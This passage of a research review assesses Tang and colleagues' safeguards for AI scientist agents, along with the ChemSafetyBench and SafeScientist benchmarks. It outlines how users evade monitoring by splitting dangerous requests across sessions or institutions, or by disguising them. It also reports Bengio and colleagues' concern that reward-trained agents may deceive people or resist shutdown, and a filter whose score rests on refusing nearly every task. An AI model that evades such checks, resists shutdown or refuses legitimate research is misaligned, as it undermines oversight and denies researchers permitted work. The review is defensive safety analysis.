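The authors use antibody synthesis to illustrate the risks. An antibody is a protein that attaches to a particular target, and scientists use antibodies in research and medicine. For each step of an automated process, the authors give the correct action, possible errors and the risks that could follow. Under their framework, the project might proceed like this:

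1. A licensed researcher asks an agent from a certified developer to make an antibody, and the institution's committee reviews the project.
2. The agent plans the work and tries it in a simulation. A critic model checks the plan for errors.
3. If the agent has not yet earned enough autonomy for laboratory work, it gives the plan to a person. Otherwise, it carries out the routine steps itself and asks experts before using a critical tool.
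4. The agent compares readings from the equipment with what it expected. If it doesn't have enough data to choose the next step safely, an expert decides.

Several checks are better than one only if they catch different errors. If the critic model uses the same LLM as the agent, both may be wrong about a chemical in the same way. The agent's plan would also pass a simulation that contains the same error. The human experts are the most independent check, but they may start approving requests without much thought if the agent sends too many.

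### What changed between the two versions

The biggest change concerns users' privacy. In 2024, Tang and colleagues wanted every agent session logged under the user's license number. Reviewers would check the logs regularly, and a user who acted irresponsibly could lose their license. The 2025 version doesn't link sessions to licenses or mention revoking a license.

Tang and colleagues now propose layered oversight. Institutions would have the main responsibility, through review boards trained in AI safety. Outside monitors would see combined, anonymous data about how people use agents, and details only about critical incidents. This would protect unpublished research and commercial secrets.

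The change also makes it harder to detect one of the risks the authors describe. Someone who splits a dangerous request into harmless parts may leave no critical incident to report, and anonymous totals wouldn't connect the parts to one person. An institution that kept its own records could still connect them, unless the user divided the requests between institutions. The 2025 introduction still proposes regular audits of usage logs but doesn't explain how they fit with the new emphasis on privacy.

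Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would have described their project's risks to an IRB themselves. The 2025 proposal would make this step stricter by having committees use standard risk assessments instead of relying on what researchers disclose. That should help when a researcher hides a risk or doesn't recognize it.

The 2025 version also adds developer certification, graduated autonomy and the interim strategy. It replaces a single independent board for checking developers with a possible mix of international standards, regional certification bodies, automated tests and peer review. Some of its claims are more cautious. The 2024 version claimed to fill a gap left by the absence of any comprehensive study, while the 2025 version says only that such studies are limited.

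### Costs and missing evidence

Tang and coauthors acknowledge that thorough safety checks slow an agent down, which could rule out some uses that need an immediate response. They also acknowledge that enforcing rules across countries would be difficult. A developer who couldn't get certification in one country might move to another, and a user could run an open model without a license.

This second problem is especially serious because the defenses the authors consider most effective include the one they expect to be hardest to enforce. They favor regulation, access controls and privacy technologies with provable guarantees, and warn that technical safeguards alone may give false assurance. Access controls may be more practical, since a laboratory can restrict its own equipment without waiting for an international agreement.

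There is also little evidence for the framework. Tang and colleagues write that "our framework implements" graduated autonomy, layered oversight and a system for checking decisions at different speeds. They also describe how they evaluate "our simulated environments". But they name no working system and report no results from one, so these passages are best read as describing a design.

Their claim about red-teaming has the same problem. They write that initial tests on chemical synthesis agents show that their criteria are effective, but they don't identify the agents, describe the tests or give the results. Elsewhere, they write that they didn't develop or test specific exploits against existing AI scientists. Both statements could be true if, for example, they tested their own experimental agents or used known attacks.

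Tang and his coauthors also exclude "robustly designed" AI scientists with comprehensive safety measures and expert knowledge from their analysis. They don't explain how to identify such a system, so the exception is hard to test. If an agent caused an accident, someone could conclude that its design hadn't been robust. The exception also fits poorly with their list of weaknesses, since even a carefully designed agent may use an LLM that makes false statements or can be jailbroken.

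These problems weaken the case for the framework as a whole more than the case for caution. Even without proof that every part of the framework works, a laboratory can justify requiring human approval before an agent uses dangerous equipment. A government considering mandatory licenses would need stronger evidence, because licenses would burden every developer and user, including those whose agents work only on a computer.

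## Have the safeguards been tested or adopted?

Researchers have tested some of the technical safeguards that Tang and colleagues propose, but mostly on written answers and simulated equipment. The two closest experiments, ChemSafetyBench and SafeScientist, share authors with the safeguards paper. Tang is one of four equal contributors to ChemSafetyBench. Kunlun Zhu, an equal contributor to the 2024 version of the safeguards paper, led SafeScientist.

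### What models know about dangerous chemicals

Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) built *ChemSafetyBench* to test whether LLMs give accurate and safe answers about chemicals. They took about 1,700 substances, mostly from official lists such as those in the Chemical Weapons Convention and US drug law, and combined them with 500 question templates to produce more than 30,000 prompts.

The prompts cover three tasks. In the first, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a hazard, such as whether briefly inhaling ethanol is lethal (it isn't). In the second, it answers a yes-or-no question about handling, such as whether to wear fire-resistant gloves with diethyl ether, which is flammable. In the third, it is asked how to make a substance in one step. It should refuse if the product is dangerous and help, with suitable precautions, if the product is harmless. Of the products, 26% are harmless.

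The yes-or-no questions matter most for honest users. Someone who asks about a poisonous pesticide and is told it is safe could be hurt without anyone intending harm. Even GPT-4o did not do significantly better than random guessing on these questions. Vicuna, a much smaller model, came close to GPT-4, but the team attributes this to biased guessing, because Vicuna did badly at describing syntheses.

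For the synthesis task, GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 10 for quality and for safety. To rate safety, it first listed the chemicals in the reply, and a separate tool looked up their official hazard classes. Disguising the requests made unsafe replies more common, though it tended to lower their quality.

The team suggests that the results were poor because LLMs split chemical names into fragments of about four to six characters, which hides the structure of the name, and because hazard data rarely appear in ordinary text. In a small trial, the team gave GPT-4o access to Google Search and Wikipedia. Its answers became more accurate, but it more often failed to finish in the allowed number of turns. This gives some support to Tang and colleagues' view that agents need outside expert knowledge.

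*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls ChemSafetyBench a "pioneering work" in chemical safety. The newest model tested on ChemSafetyBench was GPT-4o, so its scores provide little evidence about current models. The benchmark also tests written answers, so it doesn't measure behavioral safety.

### Safety checks inside a research agent

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, tested checks at several stages of an agent's work. Their system takes a research request, has several expert agents discuss ideas, uses search and scientific tools, and writes a paper. It has four safeguards:

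1. An input filter accepts the request, accepts it with a warning, or refuses it.
2. A monitor follows the agents' discussion and objects to unsafe ideas.
3. A second monitor checks how the agents use tools.
4. An ethics reviewer revises the paper before its release.

The team also built a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, with 240 risky research tasks in six fields. They took its four types of risk from the 2024 version of the safeguards paper: openly malicious requests, requests that seem innocent but have a harmful purpose, accidental harm, and tasks that are dangerous to carry out. Another 120 scenarios test the use of 30 simulated laboratory tools.

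For the main comparison, the team ran 20 of the biology tasks through SafeScientist and two earlier systems, leaving out the experiments and testing only the literature review and writing. GPT-4o rated the safety of the results, and the May 2025 preprint gives these scores:

| System | Requests refused | Safety score (out of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI | 0% | 2.45 |
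| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without the input filter | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with the input filter | 90% | 4.83 |

In the version published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, Zhu and colleagues report a 35% improvement in safety. That matches the rise from 2.45 to 3.30, which SafeScientist achieved without refusing anything. This result is more informative than the one with the filter on, because the team gave every refusal a perfect 5. With the filter on, SafeScientist refused 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the filter, so the filter's whole gain came from refusals.

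Every task in the benchmark is risky, so refusing may often have been right. But an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much ordinary research the filter would block. The claim that safety did not reduce paper quality is also weakly supported for the filtered version, because its quality scores come from only two papers.

In a separate test, the filter refused 87% of plainly worded risky requests, compared with 65% for GPT-4o alone. Across those requests and seven disguised versions, the filter averaged 79% and GPT-4o alone averaged 30%. The filter's worst result was 54%. One disguise split a request into parts but kept them in the same message. The test did not cover the harder problem that Tang and colleagues describe, in which a user makes several innocent-looking requests separately.

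The results for tools are less encouraging. The tool monitor raised the share of actions that followed the safety rules from 43.3% to only 50.0% with an honest user, and from 5.8% to 47.5% with a malicious one. It therefore did much more to counter bad instructions than to prevent the agent's own mistakes. Human reviewers judged 75% of a smaller sample both safe and correct. Their standard should have been stricter because it also required correctness, so they seem to have judged safety differently from the automatic rules.

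*SciTrace* (2026) extends SafeScientist by carrying signs of risk from one stage of a project to the next. It rates risk on five levels, from safe to blocked, and checks each tool request before the agent carries it out. It also checks whether tools that are safe separately become dangerous together. This design is closer to what a laboratory would need against someone who splits a dangerous project into parts.

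Together, ChemSafetyBench and SafeScientist test expert knowledge, red-teaming, limits on tools and the use of one AI system to check another. Neither tests graduated autonomy, training on records of how experts work, or human approval before an agent uses a critical tool. They also don't test the rules for people, which are developer certification, user licenses and committee review. Testing these rules would need a different kind of study, such as comparing accidents and delays at laboratories with and without a review committee.

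### Two alternatives

Tang and colleagues accept that AI scientists will act, and they try to surround them with safeguards. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would rather build a system that doesn't act. One part of their "Scientist AI" would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Despite its name, it is not an AI scientist in the sense used here.

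Their main worry is losing control of very capable agents. Developers often train agents by rewarding results, and an agent may learn to get the reward in unintended ways, including by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. A Scientist AI would instead learn from fixed data, with no reward for changing the outside world. It could still help design experiments by predicting their outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Suppose a laboratory accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, and an agent is about to heat a flask. If the Scientist AI estimated the chance of fire at 1 in 2,000 but could not rule out 1 in 500, it would block the action, because greater uncertainty calls for a stricter limit.

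Both groups want caution before anyone knows exactly how likely a disaster is. The guardrail would do the job that Tang and colleagues give to a critic model, and it might do it better, because it would learn in a different way than the agent does and so be less likely to share the agent's errors.

Tang and colleagues could answer that laboratory work remains dangerous without an agent, because a chemist who mixes chemicals based on a wrong prediction can cause the same explosion as a robot. A malicious user could also misuse accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that answers affect the world through the people who read them, and that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. Their proposal is a research plan, and laboratories already have agents that need supervision.

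In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (2026), Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest deciding task by task what not to fully automate. Their examples include experiments on how proteins interact, which teach students to do research, and decisions about which projects to fund or which articles to publish. A laboratory could set these limits on automation when it considers buying an agent, and a journal could include them in its guidelines. Hosseini and colleagues also suggest that each team name an "AI guarantor" who takes responsibility for the agent's contributions.

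Hosseini and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, want trained users and human oversight, but the two groups differ on when a restriction should end. Under graduated autonomy, an agent gets more freedom as it proves safe. Hosseini and colleagues would keep some tasks for people even if an agent did them perfectly, because people who stop doing research may lose the ability to judge it.

This is a problem for the triadic framework, which relies on experts to approve risky steps, because a chemist who has never planned a synthesis may not notice a dangerous one. Tang and colleagues could reply that a list of reserved tasks is a poor guide to physical danger, since the same task can be safe with one chemical and deadly with another. A laboratory could adopt both proposals by reserving some tasks for training and restricting others according to risk.

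Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) argue in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* that AI also complicates rules on research misconduct, which distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. An AI system has no intent in the relevant sense, so all its mistakes could count as honest. Licenses and certification would help if they made a particular user or developer answerable for what an agent does.

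### Does Tang's later work follow the priority?

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Science Earth*, describe a network through which AI agents, computers and laboratory instruments anywhere could find each other and divide up research. The authors include Xiangru Tang of Yale's computer science department, almost certainly the subject of this report. Tang is eighth of 13 authors and is not among the three core contributors or the two senior authors in charge, so the paper is limited evidence of Tang's own priorities.

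In the network, an agent posts a task and others bid for it. An agent qualifies if its confidence multiplied by its reputation reaches a set threshold. In one run, agents compared two ways of predicting when a group of oscillators synchronizes. The predictions differed from the simulations by 48.8% on average. The agents traced this to a faulty assumption and confirmed a correction in about 30 minutes. The correction reduced the average error to 5.8%.

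In a longer run, eight agents studied how to find rare cell types in data on 4.9 million cells from tumors and healthy tissue. They wrote 33 numbered versions of a paper over 64.9 hours, including an overnight gap of 26.8 hours. Zhao and colleagues count one structural instruction from outside, to reorganize the paper into a single column. But people had chosen the problem and set up the agents, and the laboratory results in the paper came from an earlier human study.

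One agent, called Philosophy, checked every change for unsupported claims. It stopped the work twice, once because another agent had made up a set of genetic markers. The agents also retracted four claims and fixed three programming errors. These checks protect the accuracy of the science, but they would not stop a user from posting a dangerous project that is scientifically sound.

Zhao and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate reputations or insert false results, and that a bad instruction could cause physical harm once laboratory equipment joins the network. But they write that deciding who may post problems and certify participants "can be deferred while the network remains small", even though they expect the governance problem to get worse as the network grows. Their 69 references don't include the safeguards paper.

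On one reading, this conflicts with putting safeguards before autonomy, since rules are easier to set before a network has many users. Tang's other work also focuses heavily on capability. As of January 2026, dblp listed 34 entries for Tang in 2025, and only one title, that of a survey, mentions safety. Tang now describes the work as building "self-improving agents that do real work". Such agents would make graduated autonomy harder, because an agent that changes itself after passing a safety test may need retesting.

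On the other reading, there is little conflict. Tang and colleagues never ask developers to stop building agents, and they accept autonomy where the risk is low. ChemAgent solves textbook problems, and CellForge designs models on a computer, with human checks. Researchers also need capable agents to test whether safeguards work, as SafeScientist shows.

The second reading fits most of Tang's systems better, because their mistakes have few physical consequences. It fits Science Earth less well because, although the two runs were low-risk, Zhao and colleagues designed the network to connect with laboratory robots and left the rules for those connections until later.

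### Practice in 2026

Laboratories must now supervise agents that can do much more than those in the SafeScientist tests. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that works for up to 12 hours on one question and on average runs 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

Agents have also proposed and run physical experiments. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected five agents to an instrument that sends laser light through optical fibers. They asked the agents what else the instrument could do, without suggesting a goal. One agent proposed that the scrambled light reflected from an object could identify it without forming a picture. A second agent questioned the idea until the first had set out ways to test it. The agents then took the measurements and trained a program that correctly identified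 77% of handwritten digits and 83% of clothing items.

A human scientist supervised the agents at set points and could veto unsafe actions, and the system recorded every step. This is close to what Tang and colleagues recommend, though a mistake with this instrument is less dangerous than one with a pathogen.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that, in drug research, Anthropic's models designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets. Two outside firms made and tested them. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic also says its model Mythos 5, working without human help, matched or beat skilled people at several steps of this work. Making the proteins still takes weeks, so the firms that make them have a chance to stop a dangerous design if they check for one.

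Some developers already screen users' requests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Google system that reviews each research goal and rejects those it judges unsafe. It then reviews the hypotheses separately, since a safe goal can lead to a dangerous idea. Another agent monitors the overall direction of the research, and scientists make the final decisions. These measures resemble the critic model and human oversight in the triadic framework, but that doesn't show that Google took them from Tang and colleagues.

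The US government placed an export ban on Anthropic's AI tools and later lifted it, as Majid reports in *Anthropic launches AI tool to speed up drug discovery*. Anthropic then re-released several of the tools, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a ban applies to every use of a model, whether the user is designing a toxin or sorting cell data, whereas Tang and colleagues would have committees judge each project.

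Anthropic's own safeguards are narrower. When they detect a possible risk, they pass the request from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic says that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases in its tests without rerouting, and that it is working to reduce false alarms. Some researchers still complained that the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, such as using AI to study Alzheimer's disease. A user license could help, because a developer could give a trained and vetted researcher more access than an anonymous user. That extra access would also make a stolen or misused license more dangerous, so the developer would still need to check what the researcher asks the agent to do.
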